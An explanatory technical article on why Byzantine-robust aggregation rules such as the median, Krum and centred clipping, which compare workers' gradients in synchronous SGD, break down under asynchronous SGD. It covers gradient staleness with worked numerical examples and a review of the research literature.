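# Why defences that compare workers' gradients fail under asynchronous SGD, and what can replace them

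## What is the difference between synchronous and asynchronous SGD?

Synchronous and asynchronous stochastic gradient descent (SGD) both train one machine-learning model on many computers at once. In synchronous SGD, the more common method, the model changes only after all the computers have sent their results. In asynchronous SGD, it changes each time any computer sends a result, which wastes less time when the machines differ in speed. However, asynchronous SGD is harder to protect against a broken or hostile machine, because the best-known defences compare results that many machines computed from the same version of the model, and asynchronous training never produces such a batch.

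### The two update rules

In training, a model is a list of numbers, its parameters, written x. A loss function f(x) measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient of f at x is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters slightly against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through all the data at every step, so SGD estimates it from a small random sample. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and σ² is a bound on the variance of that noise.

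When many machines share the work, a central server holds the parameters and the other machines, the workers, compute gradients. In synchronous SGD the server sends the same model x(t) to all n workers, waits for all n gradients, and steps along their average:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here η is the step size. In asynchronous SGD the server takes a step with each gradient g as it arrives, then sends the new model to the worker that has just reported, which starts computing again at once:

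x(t) = x(t−1) − η · g, where the worker computed g at the older model x(t−τ)

The number τ is the gradient's delay, or staleness. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts it so that a gradient computed on the newest model has τ = 1.

Suppose that worker A needs 2 seconds per gradient, B needs 5 and C needs 9, and that messages take no time. All three start from x(0).

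| Time | Worker reporting | Model it used | New model | Delay τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A | x(0) | x(1) | 1 |
| 4 s | A | x(1) | x(2) | 1 |
| 5 s | B | x(0) | x(3) | 3 |
| 6 s | A | x(2) | x(4) | 2 |
| 8 s | A | x(4) | x(5) | 1 |
| 9 s | C | x(0) | x(6) | 6 |

In the same 9 seconds, a synchronous server takes one step, leaving A idle for seven seconds and B for four. Over 90 seconds, the asynchronous server receives 73 gradients (45 from A, 18 from B and 10 from C), while the synchronous server completes ten rounds and receives 30. But asynchronous gradients can be out of date. In the last row of the table, C's gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point the model left six updates ago.

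### Why anyone wants asynchrony, and who uses it

Each round of synchronous SGD lasts until the slowest machine finishes. Maranjyan (2026) explains in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* that overheating and network trouble slow down individual machines even in a cluster of identical ones, and that upgrading only part of a cluster loses much of the benefit because the new machines must wait for the old ones.

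The problem is worse in federated learning, where the workers are phones or other devices that keep their users' data and send only model updates to the server. *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi, 2022) gives an example with 900 devices that take 10 seconds per gradient and 100 that take a minute. If each synchronous round draws ten devices at random, about two-thirds of rounds include at least one slow device, and the average round lasts 42.5 seconds. The asynchronous server collects ten gradients in 15 seconds on average.

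Even so, most large-scale training is still synchronous, according to Maranjyan. The clearest practical use of asynchronous SGD is in federated learning. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (Erickson and Johansson, 2026) cites large production deployments, described in 2022, where it sped up training substantially and reduced communication. Researchers are also trying it for training over slow links between unequal machines. In *HeLoCo* (2026), the workers hold data in different languages, and some run far behind the rest. When more than three workers were badly stale, discarding their updates improved the results of HeLoCo's own algorithm but worsened those of a rival based on Nesterov momentum. The value of a very old update evidently depends on how the server uses it.

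### What delays cost when every worker is honest

Until 2022 the theory made asynchronous SGD look worse than it was in practice. The standard bounds on the number of steps grew in proportion to the largest delay, τmax. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two machines, one that takes a microsecond to compute a gradient and one that takes a second. The slow machine's gradients arrive about a million updates late, so the old bounds get worse by a factor of a million, even though 99.9999% of the steps use a fresh gradient.

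Their proof compares the real model with an imaginary one in which every gradient takes effect at the moment a worker starts computing it. The two differ only by the gradients still in progress, at most one for each of the other n − 1 workers. Each gradient counts once in that difference, whether it is two updates late or a million. The proof also requires that no single gradient move the model too far. This holds automatically if the gradients have bounded length. Otherwise the server can shrink the step size for late gradients to at most 1/(4Lτ). Here L is the smoothness constant, which means that the gradient changes between any two models by at most L times the distance between them.

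With such steps, the bound on the squared length of the gradient (a measure of how far training still has to go) shrinks like n/K + σ/√K after K gradients, leaving out constants. The older bound had τmax in place of n. Synchronous SGD also has n/K + σ/√K after K gradients, so the comparison depends on which method collects gradients faster. In the example above, asynchronous SGD collects 73 gradients in the time synchronous SGD collects 30.

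Koloskova and colleagues reached a similar result at the same time by looking at the average delay. Each update makes every gradient in progress one update older, so with n busy workers the total age grows by n per update, however uneven their speeds. The table bears this out. The six delays add up to 14, the gradients that A and B are still computing at second 9 have ages 1 and 3, and the total is 18, or three workers times six updates. A few enormous delays therefore have to go with many small ones. (Koloskova and colleagues count delays from 0, which changes nothing of substance.)

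They are also precise about when the largest delay drops out. With a constant step size and no bound on the gradients, the number of steps needed to bring the squared gradient below ε is of the order

σ²/ε² + √(τavg · τmax)/ε

where τavg is the average delay. The largest delay is still there, though under a square root. It disappears if the gradients have bounded length, or if the server shrinks its steps for late gradients or simply drops them.

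For these guarantees, Mishchenko and colleagues assume that a gradient's delay is independent of the data used to compute it. They note that this can fail when inputs vary in length, because longer inputs take longer to process. Their main result also requires all workers to draw on the same data. If the workers hold different data, an error remains that further training does not remove, and its size depends on how far the workers' average gradients differ from the overall average gradient.

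Much of the work since 2022 concerns these gaps. *Ringmaster ASGD* (2025) discards gradients whose delay exceeds a threshold. It was the first fully asynchronous method with a proof that no other method can have a better worst-case running time, up to constant factors, but the proof assumes shared data. *Rescaled Asynchronous SGD* (Mahran, Maranjyan and Richtárik, 2026) proves that when workers have different data, the plain asynchronous rule trains the wrong model, because it weights each worker's data by how often the worker reports. In the example, A's data would count four and a half times as much as C's. The paper corrects this by making each worker's step size proportional to its computing time, so that A's steps are 2/9 the length of C's. The proof assumes that computing times stay fixed, though the method also worked in experiments where they fluctuated.

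Erickson and Johansson instead clip the gradients, so that any gradient longer than a set length c is scaled down to length c before the server receives it. Clipping guarantees the limit on gradient length that earlier proofs had to assume, and it removes the largest delay from the bound even when the workers' data differ. This may also explain a 2016 observation that large models needed clipping to train stably with asynchronous SGD but not with synchronous SGD.

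When workers hold different data, however, slow workers delay training in a way that no algorithm can avoid. *Bridging the Gap Between Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Asynchronous Optimization Is Surprisingly Difficult* (Tyurin, 2026) compares the best achievable training times. With shared data, the part of the time that comes from gradient noise depends on the harmonic mean of the workers' computing times, which the fast workers dominate. With different data, it depends on the ordinary average, so the server cannot ignore a slow worker. For times of 2, 5 and 9 seconds, the two means are 3.7 and 5.3, but if C slowed to 900 seconds, they would be 4.3 and 302. Tyurin proves that, at least when the target error is small, the dependence on the ordinary average remains however close the workers' gradients are to one another, unless they are equal.

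### Byzantine workers

All of these results assume that the workers follow the algorithm. Maranjyan also explicitly assumes that computing times may vary with hardware and circumstances but not through deliberate interference.

A Byzantine worker is one that may send the server anything. Lamport, Shostak and Pease introduced the term in distributed computing in 1982, and it covers accidents as well as attacks. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) lists crashes, software bugs, hardware defects, lost messages, hacked machines and maliciously labelled training data. All other workers are honest. A slow worker is honest if it computes its gradients correctly, however late they arrive.

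Proofs of robustness usually don't distinguish between fault and malice, since a guarantee against the worst possible message covers both. In practice the difference is large, because an attacker can adjust its messages to what the other machines are sending, while a machine with faulty memory does not. Otsuka and colleagues and El-Mhamdi and colleagues both assume an attacker who sees everything the honest workers compute. El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard unresponsive machines and reversed gradients as problems that existing defences already handle, and they test a subtler attack that alters each coordinate of the Byzantine gradients to evade the defence. With eight Byzantine workers, the most their set-up allowed, accuracy on an image-recognition task fell from 67% to around 40%.

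In asynchronous SGD, an attacker also controls when and how often it reports. In synchronous SGD, each worker contributes one gradient per round, so the fraction of Byzantine workers is a fair measure of the danger. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) argues that the fraction of updates that come from Byzantine workers is a more natural measure for asynchronous SGD, because a worker that reports more often has more influence. An attacker can exploit this by flooding, which means sending far more updates than any other worker.

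### Asynchronous networks are a different matter

The word "asynchronous" has a second meaning in this literature, which makes it easy to confuse defences built for one meaning with defences built for the other. In distributed computing, a network is asynchronous if there is no upper limit on how long a message may take. The server cannot distinguish a silent worker from a slow one, so if it waits for every worker, it might wait forever. El-Mhamdi and colleagues designed their algorithm, ByzSGD, for such a network, but it still trains in rounds.

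ByzSGD relies on a quorum. With n workers, of which at most f are Byzantine, the server waits in each round for the first q gradients, where

2f + 1 ≤ q ≤ n − f

The upper limit allows for f workers never answering. The lower limit ensures that most of the gradients received are honest. Both can hold only if n is at least 3f + 1. With ten workers, three of them Byzantine, the server waits for seven gradients, at least four of which are honest. It then combines them with a robust aggregator, a rule such as the median that a minority of bad inputs cannot move far. ByzSGD also replicates the server, since a single server could be Byzantine. The replicas regularly take the median of one another's models to keep them from drifting apart.

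This protection makes training moderately slower and less accurate. In tests without an attack, the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer than ordinary training to reach 60% accuracy, and final accuracy was around 5% lower.

The quorum works because the server uses only gradients from the current round. If the server in the three-worker example waited for two gradients out of three, each round would take 5 seconds, and C's first gradient would arrive four seconds after its round had closed, so the server would discard it. Asynchronous SGD would apply that gradient six updates late, with no other gradient from the same moment to compare it with.

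## How do defences that compare workers' gradients work?

The best-known defences against Byzantine workers keep the rounds of synchronous SGD and change only the last step, where the server combines the workers' gradients with a robust aggregator instead of averaging them.

Suppose the model has a single parameter. Four honest workers send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker sends −10. The average is −1.2. Because SGD moves the parameter against the gradient, the server steps in the wrong direction and the loss rises. The median in this example is 1.0 whatever the attacker sends.

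Giving the workers different weights would not protect the average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single Byzantine worker can make a weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights equal any value it chooses, because it can send a gradient that offsets all the others.

### The aggregation rules

A real model's gradients are long vectors, and there is more than one way to find the middle of a set of vectors. To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the workers' n entries for each parameter and takes the middle one. To compute the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the entries for each parameter, but it drops a fixed fraction at each end and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one number from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust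 Distributed Learning*.

A defence that works on each parameter separately can produce a vector unlike any worker's gradient. For example, if three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the update doesn't change the model.

The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point. It is the vector v with the smallest total distance to the workers' gradients:

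‖v − g₁‖ + ‖v − g₂‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖

Minimising the squared distances would give the ordinary average, which a distant point can shift a long way. With plain distances, a gradient's pull on v does not grow as the gradient moves further away. For the three vectors above, the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as their average. The geometric median has no general formula, so the server approximates it in several passes. Many papers call this rule RFA, for "robust federated averaging".

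Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one of the gradients it receives. With n workers, of which at most f are Byzantine, the server does the following:

1. For each gradient, it finds the n − f − 2 other gradients nearest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the gradient's score.
3. It takes its step with the lowest-scoring gradient and ignores the rest.

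In the one-parameter example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each gradient has two neighbours. The honest gradients score 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, while the attacker's scores about 240. Krum therefore returns 1.0.

Krum scores each gradient only on its distances to near neighbours because two Byzantine workers could together defeat a score that counted the distance to every other gradient. One would send a remote vector that shifts the centre of the whole set, and the other would send that centre. Searching for the most tightly packed group of n − f gradients would also stop this attack, but with 25 workers, 11 of them attackers, there are about 4.5 million groups to check, whereas Krum needs only the 300 distances between pairs.

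Krum discards every gradient but one, which wastes the other workers' computation and loses the noise reduction from averaging. MultiKrum instead averages the m lowest-scoring gradients. Practitioners have long preferred it, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. The server starts from an estimate v of the honest average, normally the result of the previous round. It measures how far each gradient lies from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius r to length r, and moves v by the average of the shortened differences:

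new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, r/‖gᵢ − v‖)

With v = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the honest differences in the example are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the attacker's shrinks from −10.8 to −0.5. The new estimate is 0.86, and further passes bring it towards 0.875. The attacker still has some effect, but no worker can move the estimate by more than r/n, here 0.1, in one pass. Erickson and Johansson's clipping limits a gradient's length rather than its distance from an estimate.

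### What the rules guarantee

If the server knew which workers were honest, it would average their gradients and ignore the others. The usual guarantee limits how far a rule's result can lie from that ideal:

E‖ĝ − ḡ‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

Here ĝ is the rule's result, ḡ is the average of the honest gradients, and E‖ĝ − ḡ‖² is the expected squared distance between them. The fraction of workers that are Byzantine is δ, which must stay below a limit that depends on the rule and never exceeds one half. The spread of the honest gradients is ρ², meaning the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most ρ². The constant c depends on the rule, and a smaller c is better.

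When honest workers use the same data and model, their gradients differ only through sampling noise. If that noise has variance σ², two independent gradients have an expected squared distance of at most 2σ², so ρ² can be set to 2σ². ρ² is larger when the workers have different data or use models of different ages.

The guarantee requires the exact average when there are no Byzantine workers, and also when all honest gradients are identical, since the server can then recognise them as the majority. Otherwise, some error is unavoidable, because the server can't always tell whether a small group of unusual gradients comes from attackers or from honest workers that happened to draw rare examples. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no rule can push the worst-case error below the order of δρ², however many workers there are.

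The guarantee is more useful for showing how the error scales than for bounding its size. Karimireddy and colleagues proved it for centred clipping with δ up to 0.1 and c = 4000, a constant they did not try to tighten. At δ = 0.1 the bound is 400ρ², whereas one honest gradient picked at random would have an expected squared error of at most ρ².

Krum and the two medians do not satisfy the guarantee on their own, because they can miss the average even when every worker is honest. Suppose an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median always return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem when training on images of handwritten digits, where half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. They used 16 workers, no attackers, and one image per gradient. Krum and both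 medians reached only about 75% accuracy, the share of images in the two most common classes, because they treated gradients from the other classes as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measures a rule's weakness with a coefficient κ. The rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients, so κ has roughly the same role as cδ. The table applies the paper's formulas to 25 workers. These formulas leave out numerical constants, so changes along a row are more meaningful than differences between rows.

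| Rule | 1 Byzantine | 5 Byzantine | 10 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.04 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.05 | 0.44 | 6 |
| Krum | 1.04 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.09 | 1.78 | 9 |

As Byzantine workers become rarer, the trimmed mean's error falls towards zero, while the errors of Krum and the medians level off above zero. For five Byzantine workers out of 25, the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues, which include the constants, put Krum's coefficient between 1.5 and 7.8, and MultiKrum's between 1.3 and 4.4 when it averages 20 gradients. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that MultiKrum is better in this case, though experiments generally favour it.

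A simple remedy is to average some gradients before comparing them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) divides the gradients at random into small groups, or buckets, and applies the rule to the groups' averages. With 25 workers, one attacker and buckets of five, the attacker contaminates one of the five averages. This raises the Byzantine share from 4% to 20%, but the honest averages have only a fifth of the original spread. With suitable bucket sizes, Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median then satisfy the cδρ² guarantee, although the coordinate-wise median's proven error grows with the number of parameters. Allouah and colleagues get a similar improvement without randomness by first replacing each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included.

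Without such a remedy, defences that compare gradients can be less accurate than plain averaging when workers hold different data. In one of the bucketing paper's tests, five of 25 workers copied an honest worker's gradients, which gave that worker's data too much influence. Accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 79% with the geometric median, compared with 93% with plain averaging.

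Even a small error can reverse a step if the true gradient is smaller. If the true gradient has length 1 and the defence's result is off by at most 0.5, the step's direction is wrong by at most 30 degrees. Near the end of training, the true gradient might shrink to 0.4 while the noise, and so the possible error, stays the same. The result can then point the opposite way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, broke both the coordinate-wise median and Krum by exploiting the fact that a bounded error doesn't guarantee a correct direction.

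Blanchard and colleagues rule the problem out in their guarantee for Krum by assuming that the true gradient is large compared with the noise. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, it must be more than 11 times the standard deviation of one worker's gradient for the guarantee to hold. Larger samples reduce the noise only slowly, since halving it takes four times as much data.

### Why one round of comparison is not enough

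An attacker can do damage with gradients that look normal. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, coordinated changes to gradients could get past the defences of the time. With 20% of the workers corrupt, an image classifier's accuracy fell by 50%.

Malicious workers can bias training by sending gradients that look normal. Suppose, for example, that the true gradient is 0, that honest gradients scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fifth of the workers send −1 in every round. About one honest gradient in six is lower than −1, so the malicious value does not stand out. But it shifts the average by −0.2 and, with many workers, the median by about −0.3. Over many rounds, the honest errors largely cancel, while this shift accumulates because it is always in the same direction.

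No rule applied to each round separately can solve this. Karimireddy and colleagues prove it for every method whose result would stay the same if the workers swapped names between rounds, which includes all the rules above when the server applies them afresh to each round's gradients. With enough workers, such a method has an error of at least the order of δσ²/μ on some training problems, however long it runs. μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so this error is larger when the loss is flatter.

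The server can do better by following each worker over time. In the simplified case, an honest worker's average over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker's average is still −1, which is ten standard deviations from the honest mean, so any robust aggregator can handle it. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to make its push about ten times smaller.

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) was an early use of this idea. The server keeps a running average of each worker's gradients and permanently excludes any worker whose average strays too far from the others'. The proof covers only convex losses, which have no poor local minima for training to get stuck in, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

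Karimireddy and colleagues have the workers do the averaging. Each worker i keeps a momentum vector m, updates it with every new gradient, and sends it to the server in place of the gradient:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t−1)

The number β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old gradients fade. With β = 0.9, the momentum covers roughly the last ten gradients, and the variance of the noise from honest workers falls at least tenfold. The server then applies a robust aggregator to the momentum vectors.

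With any aggregator that satisfies the cδρ² guarantee, and with suitable choices of step size and β, the average squared gradient over T rounds shrinks like

√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ))

leaving out constants. The error now goes to zero, but attackers still slow training down. For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the term in brackets is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so the same accuracy takes about six times as many rounds. Adding workers reduces 1/n but not δ.

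Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method by training an image classifier on 25 workers, with five Byzantine workers in most attacks and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping gave the best results in almost every test. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), applying a robust aggregator to workers' momentum has since become the leading approach.

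Momentum helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine throughout, because a worker's history is of little use if a different group misbehaves each round. It also removes only noise, not the effect of lasting differences between workers' data. Allouah and colleagues note that when the data differ, an error proportional to the Byzantine fraction remains whatever the algorithm.

### The attacks used in tests

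Four attacks recur in experiments. *Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) used all of them on synchronous training, and Dahan and Levy used them on asynchronous training.

- In sign flipping, a Byzantine worker reverses the direction of its update.
- In label flipping, it trains on data with wrong labels, so its gradients are correct for the wrong task.
- In "A Little Is Enough", Byzantine workers coordinate deviations small enough to pass for ordinary noise.
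- In "Fall of Empires", often shortened to "Empire", they try to turn the combined result against the true gradient.

Sign flipping and label flipping can also happen by accident, through corrupted messages or badly labelled data. The other two are deliberate attacks that target weaknesses in the aggregation rules, which makes them harder tests.

### What every rule needs

The rules differ in how they find the middle of a set of gradients, but they all rest on the same four conditions.

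1. The gradients must be present together. The median of a single gradient is that gradient, good or bad. In the general scheme that Roberts and Smyth (2022) analyse in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the server therefore collects a vector from every worker before it takes a step. Blanchard and colleagues count a missing vector as zero, which makes sense only if each round has a deadline. Centred clipping comes closest to an exception, because a single pass can handle gradients one at a time, but it needs a good estimate v to start from. Otsuka and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy the guarantee by adjusting each gradient separately and averaging the results, unless it has some such outside information.

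2. The workers must have computed the gradients on the same model, as they do in synchronous SGD. Any disagreement then comes from noise, differences in data or misbehaviour, and not from the workers having measured the slope of the loss at different points. Momentum vectors need the same treatment, since they are comparable only if the workers have received the same sequence of models.

3. Each worker must have one vote. The fraction δ counts workers, but an aggregator receives gradients. If the attacker in the first example sent five gradients alongside the four honest ones, it would control the median despite being one worker in five. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering workers in advance so that none can pose as several. Weighted aggregators, such as Dahan and Levy's, relax the requirement by letting gradients count unequally.

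4. The honest workers must be in the majority. If five workers send 1 and five send −1, the server would see exactly the same numbers whichever group was honest, so no rule could choose correctly. Some rules need a larger margin. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so with ten workers it can tolerate three Byzantine ones but not four.

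## Why can gradients of different ages not be compared like simultaneous ones?

In asynchronous SGD, the server sends each new model only to the worker that has just reported, so it receives at most one gradient for each model after x(0). In the three-worker example, only A computes a gradient at x(1) or x(2), and only B computes one at x(3). A robust aggregator, however, needs many gradients of the same model.

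Papers on defending asynchronous SGD usually give a simpler reason, which is that gradients arrive one at a time. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) calls comparison infeasible because "there is nothing to compare to or aggregate". *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) adds that a server with no training data of its own can hardly judge whether a single gradient is credible. Otsuka and colleagues point out that asynchronous SGD has no averaging step for a robust aggregator to replace. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still rules out the synchronous defences for much the same reason.

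The server could, however, keep the many gradients it received before the current one, so "nothing to compare to" is too strong if taken literally.

### Keeping each worker's last gradient

The server can keep one slot for each worker. Each arriving gradient overwrites its sender's slot, and the server then applies a robust aggregator to all n slots. Dahan and Levy use a weighted version of this scheme. A worker cannot fill more than one slot unless it can pose as another worker, a condition that Xie and colleagues regard as serious. A synchronous server can discard a second gradient that arrives under the same name in one round, but repeated reports are normal in asynchronous training.

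The scheme takes more memory and computation. The server must hold n vectors, each as long as the model, where plain asynchronous SGD needs one. It also runs the aggregator for every gradient instead of once per round. Dahan and Levy accept these overheads in exchange for robustness and note that synchronous defences have comparable ones.

The greater problem with stored gradients is their age. Plain asynchronous SGD uses a late gradient once, but a stored gradient is reused and keeps ageing until the same worker reports again. At second 9 of the three-worker example, the current model is x(5). A's slot holds a gradient computed at x(4), while B's and C's slots hold gradients computed at x(0). The two oldest gradients agree apart from noise, and the newest differs from both. As training continues, C's slot always holds a gradient between 9 and 18 seconds old, or about 7 to 15 updates old.

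### How far delay spreads honest gradients apart

Delay increases ρ², the spread of the honest gradients, and with it the cδρ² limit on a robust aggregator's error.

Suppose two honest workers draw on the same data. One computes a gradient g at model x, and the other computes a gradient h at model y. Each result is the exact gradient, written ∇f, plus noise:

g = ∇f(x) + a and h = ∇f(y) + b

The noise terms a and b average zero, are independent, and have variance at most σ². When the squared distance between g and h is multiplied out, every product that contains a single noise term, or one of each, averages to zero. This leaves

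E‖g − h‖² = ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖² + E‖a‖² + E‖b‖²

Each of the last two terms is at most σ². By the definition of the smoothness constant L, the exact gradients differ by at most L‖x − y‖. Therefore

E‖g − h‖² ≤ 2σ² + L²‖x − y‖²

The second term is the cost of delay. It is zero if both workers used the same model.

The calculation treats x and y as fixed. In real training, the later model depends slightly on the noise in the earlier gradient, because the server used that gradient to update the model. Small steps keep this dependence small, but stored gradients are still not strictly independent, and Karimireddy and colleagues' version of the guarantee requires independence.

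Suppose σ = 0.1, L = 1 and each step has length at most 0.05. Then the distance between two models 20 updates apart is at most 1.

| Updates between the two models | Greatest distance | Bound on squared difference | Compared with same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.0425 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 13.5 times |
| 20 | 1 | 1.02 | 51 times |

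The aggregator's error bound is proportional to ρ², so it rises by the same factors. At a delay of 20 updates, the bound is 51 times as large, or about seven times as large if measured as a distance instead of a squared distance. Once the delay reaches three updates, it contributes more to the bound than noise does.

The convergence bound in Gao and colleagues' paper includes a term of the same form, L²η²τ²G². G is an upper bound on the length of the vectors, so ηG is the longest possible step and τηG is the furthest the model can move in τ updates.

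These figures are upper limits, and they assume all 20 steps point the same way. If the steps had unrelated directions, the expected squared distance between the models would be 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, and the bound would rise only from 0.02 to 0.07. The harm is therefore likely to be greatest early in training, when the model moves steadily in one direction.

The size of ρ² also depends on how it is defined. Karimireddy and colleagues apply the limit to every pair of honest workers, so a single very slow worker sets ρ² for the whole set. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) uses the average over all pairs. If 19 of 20 honest workers are on the same model and the other is 20 updates away, a tenth of the pairs include the slow worker, and the average is 0.12, six times the value for simultaneous gradients.

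A better aggregator can't remove the error that a larger spread causes. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives a lower limit of b/(n − 2b) on the coefficient κ for b Byzantine workers out of n, and this limit holds whether the honest gradients vary because of noise or delay. However, it applies to rules that use only the gradient vectors. An asynchronous server also has a record of which model it sent to each worker, and it could use that record to correct for delay.

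Momentum, the main remedy for noise in synchronous training, does not remove the delay term. If its averaging cut the noise variance tenfold, the bound for gradients 20 updates apart would fall only from 1.02 to 1.002. Momentum may even make the problem worse, because it mixes in gradients from still older models. Otsuka and colleagues note that accumulating stale gradients makes momentum hard to use in asynchronous SGD even when every worker is honest.

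An attacker can also increase the spread. Any Byzantine update that the server accepts moves the model, and so increases the distance between the models that honest workers are using. Their gradients then differ more, which makes the next Byzantine gradient harder to spot. Xie and colleagues similarly warn that Byzantine behaviour may worsen staleness.

### A worked example

Let the loss be f(x) = x²/2, with a single parameter x, so the gradient at x is x. With a step size of 0.5 and fresh gradients, each update halves x, so the model moves from 8 to 4, then to 2 and to 1. Suppose four honest workers each computed a noiseless gradient at a different one of these points, and the server has stored all four. The current model is 1, so the true gradient is 1.

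The stored honest gradients are 1, 2, 4 and 8. An attacker sends 8.

The median of the five values is 4, four times the true gradient. The trimmed mean is worse, at 4.67, because dropping one value from each end removes the 1, which is the only fresh gradient, and one of the 8s, leaving 2, 4 and 8. The plain average of all five is 4.6, slightly better than the trimmed mean. Krum returns 2, but it would return 4 if the attacker sent 4 instead of 8.

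If all four honest workers had used the current model, their gradients would all be 1. The same attack would leave both the median and the trimmed mean at 1.

Most of the error comes from delay, since the median of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would be 3 even without the attacker. The attacker's 8 is also identical to an honest gradient that is three updates old, so no one could tell from the value alone that it is malicious.

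With the same step size, the median takes the model from 1 to 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, which leaves the loss at 0.5. Suppose the worker whose slot held the honest 8 then reports a fresh gradient of −1. The slots now hold −1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Only the fresh gradient has the right sign, but the median is 2, so the model moves to −1 − 0.5 × 2 = −2. The loss there is 2, four times as high as before.

The example also shows a limit of the usual guarantee, which bounds how far the aggregator's output can be from the average of the honest gradients it receives. The median, 4, is close to that average, 3.75, but far from the gradient at the current model, 1, which is what the server needs. Delay therefore causes two errors. It spreads out the honest gradients, which makes it easier for an attacker to distort the result, and it moves their average away from the current gradient.

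Both errors appear in Dahan and Levy's analysis. Their bound on the aggregated vector's squared error has two terms due to delay, each proportional to (Lτ)², where τ is the longest delay. The aggregator's constant multiplies one term, while the other would remain even with a perfect aggregator. The synchronous version of their method has neither. They limit both terms by having workers compute gradients at a running average of past models, which changes less and less during training. The delay terms then shrink like 1/t² after t updates, fast enough to keep the overall convergence rate comparable to the synchronous one. The proof covers only convex losses.

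Whether a defence rejects fresh or old gradients depends on which are more common. In the worked example, most gradients are old and the trimmed mean discards the fresh one. *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) illustrates the opposite case. Several fresh gradients cluster around the true one, while an honest but slow worker sends a much longer vector that lies far from the cluster. The slow worker's gradient is correct for the model it received, but it looks like an attack to an aggregator.

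### Curvature decides how old is too old

Damaskinos and colleagues, who introduced an early defence called Kardam, argue that the age at which gradients stop being comparable depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the model's parameters change. They describe a "window of synchrony" within which a synchronous method can still work on asynchronous gradients. This window is narrower when the loss curves more sharply near the current model.

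If the loss were a straight slope, its gradient would be the same everywhere and age would not matter. If the loss were x²/200, which has a hundredth of the worked example's curvature, three updates from x = 8 with the same step size would move the model only to 7.88. The four honest gradients would range from 0.0788 to 0.08, and a single attacker could shift their median only slightly.

The bound derived above gives a rough size for the window. Delay contributes less than noise as long as L‖x − y‖ is below √2 · σ. If each step has length s, this holds for gradients up to

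√2 · σ / (L · s)

updates apart. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the window is about 2.8 updates when L = 1, and 28 updates when L = 0.1. When L = 10 it is less than one update, so even consecutive gradients differ more through delay than through noise. L is a worst case over all models and directions, though. The curvature that matters is the curvature along the path the model has actually taken, which may be much lower.

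If the server knew that curvature, it could bring old gradients up to date. For a model with many parameters, the Hessian matrix H describes the curvature: it records how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. For models that are not too far apart,

∇f(current model) ≈ ∇f(old model) + H · (current model − old model)

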